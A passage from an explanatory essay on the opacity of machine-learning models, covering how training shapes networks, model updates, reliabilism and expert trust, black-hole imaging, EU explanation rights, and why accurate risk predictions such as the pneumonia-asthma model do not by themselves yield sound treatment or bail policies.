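where the slope measures how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight alone. Take a toy model with two weights, u and v, whose output is u·v, and suppose the correct output is 1. With the squared error (u·v − 1)² as the loss, the slope for u is 2v(u·v − 1). If u = 0.5 and v = 1, the slope is −1, and with a learning rate of 0.1, u rises to 0.6. If u = 0.5 and v = 2, the output is already correct and u does not move. Meanwhile v is changing too, in a way that depends on u. With billions of weights, each step alters the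 conditions for every later step.

Ecologists often cannot solve the equations that describe how individual predators and prey affect each other. Machine-learning researchers have a similar problem with training. They have the advantage of knowing the exact update rule and being able to watch every weight, but in realistic networks they rarely have a formula for predicting where training will end. They have to run the training, observe it, and generalise from experiments, which brings in the usual weaknesses of experimental science. Stein and Raidl mention tests that favour the result the researchers hope for, vague concepts, and findings that others could not reproduce.

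Both the content and the order of the training data affect what a network learns. In 2009 Bengio and colleagues trained a network to recognise rectangles, ellipses and triangles. Its accuracy on new images depended on whether training began with simple shapes, such as squares and circles, and on when it switched to more varied ones. Koh and Liang later altered a single training image too slightly for anyone to see, and the retrained network changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images. An engineer could not have predicted this effect by looking at the image. The alteration was deliberate, however, so an ordinary error in the bank's records is unlikely to have as large an effect.

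### Whether some of this opacity is irreducible

Stein and Raidl argue that all three features are part of how networks learn. Removing them would mean no longer training a network in the usual sense, so some of the opacity may be irreducible.

The claim that feedback and dependence on order make the outcome of training opaque is plausible for neural networks but not for machine learning in general. Many banks use logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about an applicant by a weight and adds up the results. Its training also involves feedback, since the best change to one weight depends on the others. But under mild conditions its loss has a single lowest point, and training that runs long enough ends there whatever the starting weights, so feedback alone doesn't make the outcome opaque. Dependence on order is also avoidable. Søgaard gives the example of ID5R, which builds a decision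 tree one case at a time and is guaranteed to produce the same tree whatever the order of the cases.

For a neural network, the engineer could store the starting weights and the order of the data, then replay the training. That would give her a complete record but little insight. Søgaard estimates that a summary of the training history would have to cover at least m × n² interactions for n weights and m batches of data. With a million of each, that is 10¹⁸ interactions.

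Researchers may not need to predict the path of each weight if they can describe training at a coarser level. Ecologists can describe how fox and rabbit populations rise and fall even though they cannot calculate the fate of each animal. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for such a level for training.

Their most pessimistic remark is that reducing opacity might be a "pipe dream" unless models are built to be readable from the start. This does not follow from their argument about learning, because how a model came about is a separate question from what rule it uses, as Søgaard's lucky network shows. Training that is impossible to follow could still produce the "exactly one of the two" network, which anyone can read. Researchers will have to try reading the inside of a large network to find out whether they can.

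### Models that change after an update

Even a user who has learned what to expect from a model may no longer know after its makers retrain it. Hatherley calls a model update-opaque if experts cannot say why its current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. If the bank's model would have given Ana the card before an update but refuses her after it, she may learn from an explanation of the current model what counted against her, but not what changed. The same problem can arise between two branches if each retrains its copy of the model on its own customers.

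People who work with a model gradually learn when to trust it. Hatherley cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which an update upset these expectations, and people and model together performed worse until the people had adjusted. Bansal's team proposed a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. For example, suppose the bank's old model is correct on 900 of 1,000 past loans and the new one on 920, including 850 of those 900. Accuracy has gone up, but compatibility is 850/900, or about 94%, and the clerk will meet 50 errors in cases where she had learned to trust the model. Developers can aim for higher compatibility, but accuracy then usually improves less.

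A high score means fewer surprises, but it doesn't explain the ones that remain. Hatherley thinks explanations comparing the two versions might help, but warns that they could be as unreliable as other explanations added to a complex model afterwards. If both versions were readable, the clerk could compare them directly.

### What the data might reveal later

Müller uses the term "deep opacity" for cases where no one can know everything that someone could learn from a set of data, even with perfect knowledge of the model. Ana's application contains her address, her income and three months of card payments. Even if the bank published its eight-line scoring rule, no one could tell her everything that someone might learn from these data, because that depends on methods that researchers have yet to invent and on other data that someone may one day combine with hers. For example, someone might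 be able to tell from the payments that she is ill before she knows it herself. Müller concludes that she cannot give properly informed consent, and that the bank cannot promise that its records will stay anonymous.

Müller says that not even an expert can remove deep opacity, but one of his own suggestions limits it. Suppose the bank only wants to know what share of its customers gamble. Each customer tosses a coin in private. On heads she answers truthfully, and on tails she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If a share p of customers gamble, the expected share of "yes" answers is

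p/2 + 1/4

so 35% "yes" answers suggest that about 20% gamble. A gambler says "yes" with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4. A single "yes" is therefore only three times as likely to come from a gambler, and no future method can get more than that out of the answer. The protection weakens if the bank asks her many related questions, and the trick is useless for deciding on one person's credit card, where the bank needs to know about her in particular.

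### What working scientists complain of

In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) doubts that Humphreys's definition describes the trouble scientists actually have, starting with its term "relevant elements". If an element is a large part of the computation, such as a whole layer of the bank's network, there are few elements and the engineer can list what each one produced. If an element is a single multiplication, there are far too many to know, but it is hard to see why any one of them should be relevant.

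The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek tried to repair the definition by calling a process opaque if a person cannot survey all the steps that justify its result. Beisbart replies with a thought experiment about Susan, a super-scientist who knows and has checked every step of a simulation. She may still not understand the result, because she may not see which earlier steps made a later value high or be able to say how the result would have differed if one step had gone wrong. Beisbart therefore calls a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

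Beisbart's later chapter, *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (2026), starts from statements by working scientists, who report difficulty with particular tasks, such as accurately predicting what a model will do. Beisbart asks what causes these difficulties and concludes that opacity in Humphreys's sense is only part of the explanation. Another cause is that researchers lack informative descriptions of models at a higher level than weights and calculations.

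Humphreys illustrates the difference with an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of data in which nobody could recognise temperature or turbulence. The number of molecules is not an obstacle for physicists, because they already have those concepts. Researchers who study large networks mostly lack equivalent concepts. Doboszewski and Elder describe a related problem with simulations of the hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. They argue that these simulations are opaque because the modellers do not fully understand why the simulations succeed in some respects and fail in others, a problem that goes beyond the number of computational steps.

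Beisbart leaves open whether "opacity" should cover all these difficulties or name one central cause. Using it for all of them is harmless as long as people say which difficulty they mean. For someone who wants a usable policy, the lack of a higher-level description is more serious than the number of steps, because a usable policy has to be short and general, which a list of steps is not.

| Kind of opacity | What would remove it |
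|---|---|
| The owner keeps the model secret | Disclosure, by choice or by court order |
| The person lacks technical skill | Training, or help from an expert |
| The rule is too complex to grasp | A much smaller model, or an accurate short description of the large one |
| The rule is readable but makes no sense | Evidence about why the pattern holds in the world |
| The code may differ from the stated algorithm | Access to the code, and someone to check it |
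| Something went wrong in one run | A log of the data and hardware in that run |
| Nobody can say how training led to the weights | A theory that predicts the results of training, or a simpler way of learning |
| An update changed the answer | Readable rules for both versions |
| Nobody knows what the data may reveal later | Not collecting the data; adding noise at collection only limits the risk |

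## Is a reliable model enough, or must its rule be known?

Suppose Ana's bank has years of records showing that its network predicts loan defaults well, though nobody can say what rule it follows. Some philosophers think that such evidence, if good enough, entitles the bank to believe the network's predictions. Others reply that the evidence may not cover new conditions, that a correct prediction doesn't explain why people default, and that the bank owes Ana a reason she can contest. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others.

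### Belief without knowledge of the rule

Reliabilism is the view, in the theory of knowledge, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing that there is a tree ahead without knowing how vision works. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, applies this idea to algorithms under the name computational reliabilism. The argument has two premises:

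1. A person is justified in believing a model's output if a reliable system produced it.
2. People can find out that a system is reliable without knowing its decision rule.

It follows that people can be justified in believing an output even if nobody knows the rule behind it.

Durán calls a system reliable if it tends to produce true or scientifically valid outputs across a suitable range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. This definition makes the first premise more plausible, because a lucky run of correct answers doesn't make a system reliable. But it makes the second premise harder to defend, because a track record covers only past cases.

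Durán therefore asks for more than a track record. Engineers can show that the system is accurate and handles errors and new data properly. Subject experts can show that its design drew on accepted concepts and theories. The wider scientific community can repeat the results, compare them with existing knowledge, and debate them. Biologists trust microscopes for similar reasons, because the makers applied the laws of optics, users are trained, and other biologists can judge disputed observations.

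Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches research papers and drug data for links between diseases, genes and medicines. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a team led by Richardson used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. The system used a proven search method and contained much established biomedical knowledge. Other researchers then warned that the drug might weaken the body's defences against viruses and endanger patients with poor immunity. Richardson's team largely accepted the warning, and further laboratory tests supported the original proposal. Durán thinks this debate helped make the output trustworthy because it established which patients the proposal did not suit.

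### A face classifier with a high score

A high test score alone does not satisfy Durán. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. About 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network's AUC was 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the level of guessing, which suggested that the first result did not come from memorising the photographs.

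Durán still denies that anyone was justified in believing the network's outputs. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to research on crime. Durán also argues that transparency would not have helped. Wu and Zhang could have pointed to the distances between facial features that led to each output, but that would not have shown that such distances are evidence of criminality.

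This is right, but knowing the rule could still have given people a reason to reject the network. If it had turned out to respond to some difference in how the two groups' photographs were taken, people could have dismissed it without any knowledge of criminology. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, notes that scientists find shortcuts of this kind hard to anticipate because they often cannot put what a network relies on into meaningful human concepts. They then cannot establish that its outputs respond to the standards of their field. Knowing a model's rule may therefore be enough to undermine belief in the model, though it is not enough to justify that belief.

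The example also raises a problem for the second premise. The makers of BenevolentAI can point to the medical knowledge they put into it. If a network is trained on raw data, however, someone may have to inspect it to find out whether it has learned anything that resembles accepted theory. Durán suggests that experts could instead check the outputs afterwards, as clinical trials check a proposed drug, but admits that this shifts the reliability from the system to the people who interpret its outputs.

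### Trusting a model like an expert

People rely on reasoning they cannot follow whenever they take a doctor's advice. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that this is rational even when the patient has not examined the evidence, could not learn to examine it, and would not understand how it supports the diagnosis. The patient can have good reasons to believe that the doctor has good reasons for the diagnosis. Ross (2022) argues in *AI and the expert* that people could rely on some opaque models in the same way.

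According to Ross, people often want transparency because they want to know whether a model deserves their trust, and there are other ways to find that out. Patients trust doctors partly because medical boards examine and license them, and similar institutions could examine models. Ross adapts Hardwig's conditions so that an opaque model is acceptable in an important matter only if

- neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the same scale,
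- no transparent model could do it in practice, and
- nobody could explain the opaque model well enough in the time available.

Ross acknowledges that many models already in use would fail this test. The model at Ana's bank probably would, since other banks score applicants with formulas that people can read. The conditions are easier to meet in forecasting extreme weather or planning global food production, where Ross stresses that refusing to use a model also has downsides.

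But a doctor who has good reasons can explain them to another doctor, and a patient can ask for a second opinion. If even the engineers cannot say how a model reaches its outputs, nobody has the reasons that Hardwig's patient relies on. Ross replies that expertise comes from sustained and systematic inquiry, and that a model's search for patterns in data can count as inquiry. This may explain why the model is often right, but still nobody can check its reasoning in a particular case. The comparison with doctors therefore works better for models that specialists understand and the public does not.

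A network would also need different licensing tests from a doctor. A doctor who passes an exam on chest X-rays can usually be relied on to look at the lungs, but a network with the same score may have used the marker in the corner of the image.

### Do people ask too much of machines?

Defenders of opaque models sometimes say that critics apply a double standard. Ross attributes to Zerilli and colleagues the view that many proposed regulations would hold AI to a higher standard of transparency than is normal for people, and higher than is necessary. A judge who refuses bail gives a few sentences of reasons. Nobody asks what happened in her brain, and she may be mistaken about why she decided as she did. If those reasons are enough from a judge, it seems unfair to demand that a model's makers explain its inner workings.

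The argument works against people who insist on seeing every weight, but it does not show that reliability is enough. The judge's few sentences of explanation are useful even if they omit most of her thinking. An appeal court can check whether she relied on something the law forbids, and the next defendant can ask her to apply the same reasons. If a network outputs only a risk of 0.73, the court has no reasons to check and the defendant has none to invoke. Treating the judge and the network equally would mean asking whoever uses the network for the same kind of reasons.

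Ross also reports a reply by Günther and Kasirzadeh, who accept that a double standard exists but consider it appropriate. One possible justification is scale, since a prejudiced loan officer can mistreat only the customers she sees, whereas a bank can use one faulty model on every applicant.

### When the track record runs out

A model that was reliable on past cases may fail on a new case that differs from them. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network that estimated how much matter the universe contains, to within about 10%, from the properties of a single simulated galaxy. It was trained on galaxies from one simulation program and failed on galaxies from another. A network trained on galaxies from the second program also failed on those from the first. Because the networks were opaque, the researchers could not easily tell why.

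Durán accepts that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another. Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, although reporters found that IBM had exaggerated many of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local doctors thought best. Durán also acknowledges Humphreys's worry that a system can be right in nearly all cases and still make a few disastrous mistakes. An average score hides these because it counts every mistake equally.

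Someone who knows the rule can often see such a failure coming, as with the factory's temperature sensors, while people who know only the track record find out afterwards. A defender of reliability can answer that regular, independent checks would also catch the problem, and in some sciences they do.

### Checking a picture of a black hole

The Event Horizon Telescope is a group of radio telescopes around the world that together act like one dish the size of the Earth. They pick up only a small part of the signal from a black hole, so very different pictures can fit the same data. To get one picture, the imaging algorithms have to add assumptions, for example that the image is fairly smooth. The team therefore used several methods and trusted only the features on which the methods agreed. They trusted the bright ring, which appeared with nearly all methods and settings, but not the bright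 spots on it, whose positions changed from one to another.

Agreement between methods is good evidence only if they don't make the same mistakes. Suppose two methods each have a 10% chance of producing a false ring. If their errors are independent, the chance that both produce one is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the same faulty assumption causes both errors, the chance is still 10%.

The work is slow. The astronomers' 2025 image came from data they had collected in 2021. Machine learning could speed up the work, and Doboszewski and Elder argue that opacity need not make the results unreliable if researchers train the model on a wide range of physical possibilities, track any bias their choices introduce, and first test the method where other methods have already given trustworthy answers. Where no such answers exist, researchers should trust the results only if independent methods agree.

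A model's opacity can be harmless when people can check its results, as in a search for asteroids in images from the Hubble Space Telescope. About 11,000 volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, which researchers used to train a classifier. It then flagged 2,487 possible new trails in the full archive, and astronomers confirmed 1,701 of them. Almost a third remained unconfirmed, but this did little damage because an astronomer can judge whether an image shows a trail without knowing how the classifier works. However, this check covers only what the classifier flagged. Someone would have to search a sample of the other images to estimate how many trails it missed.

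PRIMO, a machine-learning method for black hole images, produced an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that was twice as sharp as the original. It had learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes which fine details tend to go with which coarse features, and it used these patterns to add detail that the telescopes could not resolve. Doboszewski and Elder do not consider the added detail reliable, because no independent method can check it. PRIMO's developers also published a version blurred to the telescopes' own resolution, which is easier to compare with other images. Even for this version, agreement with other images is weaker evidence than it seems, because PRIMO's training relied partly on a mass estimate from the earlier analysis of the same data.

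The simulations may also be wrong. The astronomers tested simulations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy against eleven observed facts, and none matched all eleven. Six seemed to match at first, but each failed at least one test when the astronomers ran it for longer. A method trained on these simulations could learn their mistakes. Simulations of M87 match observations better, so this is less of a worry there.

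PRIMO is not a deep network, and its steps are easier to follow than those of the asteroid classifier. Yet the classifier's confirmed finds are more trustworthy than PRIMO's finest details, because people could check those finds. Doboszewski and Elder also point out that a mistake in astronomy is unlikely to hurt anyone, and they see good reasons to prefer readable models in criminal justice.

### Can an opaque model explain anything?

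Even a perfectly reliable model may seem useless to a scientist who wants to know why something happens. *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan 2022) argues that the bigger obstacle to understanding is usually "link uncertainty" rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting what the model relies on to the phenomenon.

Sullivan adopts a view of explanation on which a model helps people understand something if it captures what would have happened had things been different. For example, a model of skin cancer might support the claim "if this pattern had not been there, the mole would not have been a melanoma". The claim has to be true of moles, and only evidence from outside the model can show that it is.

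In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan compares two networks that are about equally opaque. One, from 2017, distinguished melanomas from harmless moles in photographs better than dermatologists did. The other, from 2018, classified people as gay or heterosexual from photographs of their faces. Its makers, Wang and Kosinski, wanted to support a theory that hormones influence both sexual orientation and face shape. Doctors already have plenty of evidence that the appearance of a mole matters, so they can learn something from the first network. The supposed link between face shape and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial, so people learn much less from the second.

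Researchers need to know which features a model uses before they can look for outside evidence about them. Wang and Kosinski used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a classification. The maps showed that the network relied heavily on make-up and hairstyle, which provide little evidence about the hormone theory. Sullivan argues that researchers need this kind of broad description of what a model uses, but can often do without the details of how it computes.

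The pneumonia model that treated asthma as a good sign had a similar problem. Its developers wanted to know which patients could safely recover at home, but their data came from patients treated in hospital. They assumed that a low risk of dying in hospital meant a low risk at home. A readable model trained on the same data revealed the mistake by giving a low risk to asthma patients, who had received extra care. The researchers inferred, without examining the inside of their more accurate neural network, that it had probably learned the same pattern, and they did not put it into use.

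### Why higher stakes call for more evidence

Scientists never have complete proof, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call the problem inductive risk, and a short calculation shows the idea. Let p be the probability that a hypothesis is true, A the cost of accepting it if it is false, and B the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting it has the lower expected cost if (1 − p)·A is less than p·B, which means that

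p > A / (A + B)

p has to exceed 0.5 if wrongly accepting the hypothesis is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, and 0.9 if it is nine times as bad.

Sullivan argues that when an opaque model's mistakes would do more harm, researchers need stronger outside evidence that the patterns it uses hold in the world. They also need a more detailed and trustworthy account of what those patterns are, even if a better method of extracting them takes far more computing. Researchers need little of either for a network that reads handwritten digits, but a great deal of both for the network that classified faces, because people have used theories that read character from faces to justify racism and eugenics, and because gay people face discrimination in much of the world.

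Sullivan suggests that the stakes affect whether someone understands at all. Zoe and Thijs are both looking for a flat on a website that recommends listings chosen by "users like you". Zoe needs one soon and has reason to fear that the site filters by nationality, while Thijs is in no hurry and has no such worry. According to Sullivan, Zoe must be able to answer more questions than Thijs about what would have changed her recommendations before she counts as understanding them.

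This seems doubtful. If both have read the same explanation, they seem to understand it equally well, but Zoe needs to understand more. Either way, someone deciding how much a website should reveal has to consider how much a mistake would harm its users.

Sullivan's claims are about when a model helps people understand something, and they leave open whether reliability is enough to justify using it. A hospital could therefore have good grounds for acting on a model's warnings even if its researchers did not know what caused the illness.

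### What a judge owes that a doctor does not

The people a model affects may need reasons even if they don't want to understand the phenomenon. Sullivan compares COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, with an imaginary model that helps doctors choose patients for extra cancer screening. Suppose both models use a person's postcode, and that one neighbourhood has more arrests because of police methods and more cancer because it used to be a toxic waste site.

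The doctor can tell a patient that people from her area have a higher risk. The judge cannot refuse parole on the same grounds, because the prisoner can object that what matters is what he himself would do. Sullivan uses the example of identical twins, where a doctor may well choose a treatment because it worked for the patient's twin, but a judge may not sentence a man for what his twin did. A judge who uses statistics has to connect them to relevant facts about this prisoner and to standards of fairness.

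A more accurate model would not remove the prisoner's objection. Neither would a readable one, since he already knows that the postcode counted against him. This example does not refute Durán's theory, because the theory concerns belief. The judge may be justified in believing that the prisoner's risk is high without being justified in keeping him in prison for that reason.

An explanation also has to be true if people are to use it to contest a decision. Sullivan notes that a shop such as Amazon can explain a recommendation by saying "people who bought this product also bought this other one". If the aim is to sell more, the company can test different sentences and keep the one that works best, whether or not it describes how the model chose the product.

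### Explaining the rule to those who run the system

Most debate about explanations concerns people like Ana. In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, Strandburg argues that the people who run a decision system also need explanations from each other. In a parole system, for example, a legislature may set the goals, an agency may turn them into criteria, and a board may apply the criteria to prisoners. The agency has to explain to the legislature why its criteria serve the goals. Board members have to know what the criteria already cover, or they may count the same fact twice or overlook one the criteria omit.

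If the agency adopts an opaque model as its criteria, it can still explain a good deal about the model's design and how the board should use it, including what the model predicts, which data its makers used, and why the agency preferred it to other models. Strandburg thinks such information can serve many of the traditional purposes of explaining a rule. But opacity makes it harder to judge whether the model will work in unusual cases or new situations, and harder for data scientists to work with experts on the subject. The reasons Strandburg asks for are thus mainly the agency's reasons for choosing the criteria, and the agency owes those reasons to everyone who has to approve, apply or review the criteria.

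### When secrecy suits the decision-maker

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) focus on deliberate opacity. A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts for another but has its own interests and is hard to supervise. In their account, the public is the principal, and the agents are the agencies and companies that build and use the models.

Those agents often say that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help people cheat. Such claims can be true, but agents can also use them to hide a biased or carelessly built model. Cofone and Strandburg therefore would not let the agents decide whether to disclose. For instance, when an agency orders a custom model, the contract pays the developer, who then doesn't need secrecy to recover its costs. Similar caution is warranted when a model is technically opaque, because the decision-maker chose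 that type of model, and a more readable one is often only slightly less accurate.

One proposal is to start with the model's errors, which decision-makers can publish without giving away secrets or helping anyone cheat. Suppose a bank's model misjudges 100 of 1,000 applicants. It turns down 90 who would have repaid and accepts 10 who do not. Its accuracy would be the same if the mistakes were split evenly, but here most of them harm applicants. Under the proposal, a strong imbalance like this, or a large difference between social groups, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure. The bank could try to rebut it, perhaps by showing that one default costs as much as the profit on many good loans. If it failed, it might have to disclose the characteristics of its training data, the model's objective and the main design choices.

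Cofone and Strandburg thus ask first for evidence about errors and then for a justification of the design. Both can be given even for a model that nobody can read. But the errors may be hard to measure. The bank never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so it has to estimate the 90 wrongful refusals, and it benefits from a low estimate.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions, as Strandburg notes. Under the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a person must receive an explanation of her own case that is clear enough for her to challenge the result. Evidence that the credit agency's ratings are accurate on average would not meet this requirement.

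The judges also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the court or the data-protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The company therefore cannot decide by itself what to withhold. Cofone and Strandburg also want to prevent companies from making this decision alone.

The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk. If Ana believed the refusal had harmed her fundamental rights, she could ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the data-protection rule, this right also covers decisions that a person makes based on a model's output. An employee who turned Ana down after seeing her score would have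 to explain how much the score had mattered and what else had counted.

Ana may not be able to rely on the right to an explanation before December 2027. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from those duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so the delay may affect it too.

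## Why is an accurate predictor not yet a policy?

A person who can read every line of a model may still not know what to do with its output. The small network for the temperature sensors, for example, gave the same output when the machine needed an emergency stop and when nothing was wrong. To turn a predictor into a policy, a person also has to know how each possible action would change the outcome and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

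### The pneumonia study

The pneumonia model that treated asthma as a good sign came from a mid-1990s project in Pittsburgh that aimed to save money by treating low-risk patients at home. The researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients would die. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, describe one set of records they used, which covered 14,199 adults, all hospitalized with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died.

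*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program, which learned if-then rules, revealed that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients. This was because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. Without hospital care, their risk of dying would have been much higher than average.

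The researchers knew several ways to correct this pattern in the neural networks, such as retraining them without asthma patients, but they worried more about similar patterns nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women had also received extra care, a network might rate pregnancy as a sign of low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a single weight that anyone could see and change.

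Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a model that was accurate and readable. It adds up a risk score from a separate curve for each feature, such as age or temperature, and from a few grids for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. As in the earlier study, asthma lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the earlier study had missed. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

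A doctor can repair this model by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. But the records do not show how much to raise it, because hospitals almost always gave patients with asthma intensive care. Retraining the model without the asthma feature might not help, since the records also include wheezing, which the model could use as a proxy for asthma. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves show correlations, and that experts have to work out the causes.

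### Risk under current care and the effect of an action

An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose 5% of asthma patients with pneumonia die if they receive intensive care and 20% die without it, while 10% of other patients die under their usual hospital care. A hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of them with asthma, and a model that predicts both groups' current death rates perfectly. The hospital decides to send home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8%.

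| | Patients | Deaths under current care | Deaths if the "low-risk" group goes home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| No asthma | 900 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 95 | 110 |

The policy sends home the patients who gain most from staying, and 15 more people die. The prediction of 5% was correct, but it was the risk under current practice. To choose an action, the hospital needs to know the action's effect, which is the difference between the risk with it and the risk without it. Intensive care lowers the risk for asthma patients by 15 percentage points. For the other 900 patients, the example gives the risk under only one kind of care, so it doesn't show which of them could safely go home. Deleting the asthma term would not fix the model either, because the model would then give asthma patients a risk of roughly 10%, half their risk without intensive care.

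The same prediction can be right for one purpose and dangerous for another. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. As long as hospitals do not change what they do, an insurer forecasting next year's deaths needs the risk under current care.

Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged that their hospital records could not show how patients would do at home, so they planned a second study that included people treated at home.

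### A harmful policy can pass its next test

In the asthma example, the hospital would probably notice its mistake, because 20% of a group with a predicted risk of 5% would die. In other cases, the harm makes the predictions look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival, which a model estimates from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond best to it.

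Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 patients of each kind. When all of them receive radiotherapy, 60 with slow tumours and 40 with fast ones are alive after six months. Radiotherapy does not affect survival among patients with slow tumours, but without it only 20 of those with fast tumours survive. The new policy therefore causes 20 more deaths within six months. Yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the survival gap between the two groups has grown, so anyone who monitored only the AUC would call the policy a success.

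A model that helps patients can also look less accurate once it is in use. If doctors use it to find patients at high risk and then treat them successfully, those patients survive and the predictions look worse. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk of death do die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start to act on it, then acting on it has changed nobody's outcome, and it was useless for deciding on treatment. Their proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one, but a single case is enough to show that accuracy after deployment doesn't prove benefit. According to *From algorithms to action*, the existing guidelines for checking prediction models in cancer care do not protect patients against this kind of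 harm.

### From a risk to an action

Even a hospital that knew the effect of every treatment would still have to decide how much risk justifies acting. Let p be the probability that a patient needs hospital care. Let C_act be the cost of acting needlessly, here by admitting someone who would have recovered at home, and C_miss the cost of failing to act when it was needed. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. As with accepting a hypothesis, this means comparing (1 − p)·C_act with p·C_miss, and admitting the patient is better if

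p > C_act / (C_act + C_miss)

If a missed case is four times as bad as a needless admission, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 5%.

How bad each mistake is depends on people's values, which the model does not contain. Two hospitals could reasonably use the same model with different thresholds, for instance because one has few free beds and a needless admission there keeps out someone else. A patient who lives alone may also weigh the two mistakes differently than a hospital accountant would.

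Ambrosino and colleagues showed how much the relative cost of the two mistakes affects the resulting rules. Their program selected a new set of if-then rules for each cost ratio. When both mistakes cost the same, the rules classed 98.9% of the test patients as low-risk and were right about 89.9% of all patients, but almost 10% of the "low-risk" patients had died. When wrongly calling a patient low-risk cost 30 times as much as the opposite mistake, the rules classed only 34.9% as low-risk. About 1% of these had died, which was roughly the death rate the clinicians would accept, but the rules were right about only 44.6% of all patients.

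The formula assumes that acting prevents the harm completely. Often it only makes the harm less likely. *Data-Driven Decisions for Reducing Readmissions for Heart Failure* therefore combines a patient's predicted risk of returning to hospital with the cost of extra support after discharge, the cost of a readmission, and the share of readmissions that the support prevents. If that share is 25%, a readmission costs 12,000 euros and the support costs 600 euros (the prices are invented), the support is worth its cost when

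p × 0.25 × 12,000 > 600

which again gives a threshold of 20%. But the calculation uses the same 25% for every patient. If the support works best for people at moderate risk and hardly at all for those at the highest, a hospital that ranks patients by risk will spend its money on the wrong ones.

### Outcomes that nobody has seen

The effect of an action is hard to estimate because each person receives only one of the possible actions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that has a machine for adding oxygen to the blood but doesn't use it for anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Suppose this rule excludes patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. If the machines improved enough to save many of them, the hospital's records would not show it, because none of these patients would receive the treatment.

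Courts face the same problem when judges decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home. The court learns whether he would turn up for trial only if the judge releases him. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on such cases from New York City. They estimated that letting the model choose whom to jail could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court.

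Both figures depend on what would have happened to people whom the judges jailed and the model would have released. Researchers can estimate these outcomes from released defendants with similar records, but they must assume that the judges had no other useful information. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and a judge releases 60 of them, of whom 6 miss their trial. The model would predict that 4 of the 40 in jail would have missed trial too. But if the judge jailed those 40 because they had told her in court that they planned to leave the state, the true number could be far higher.

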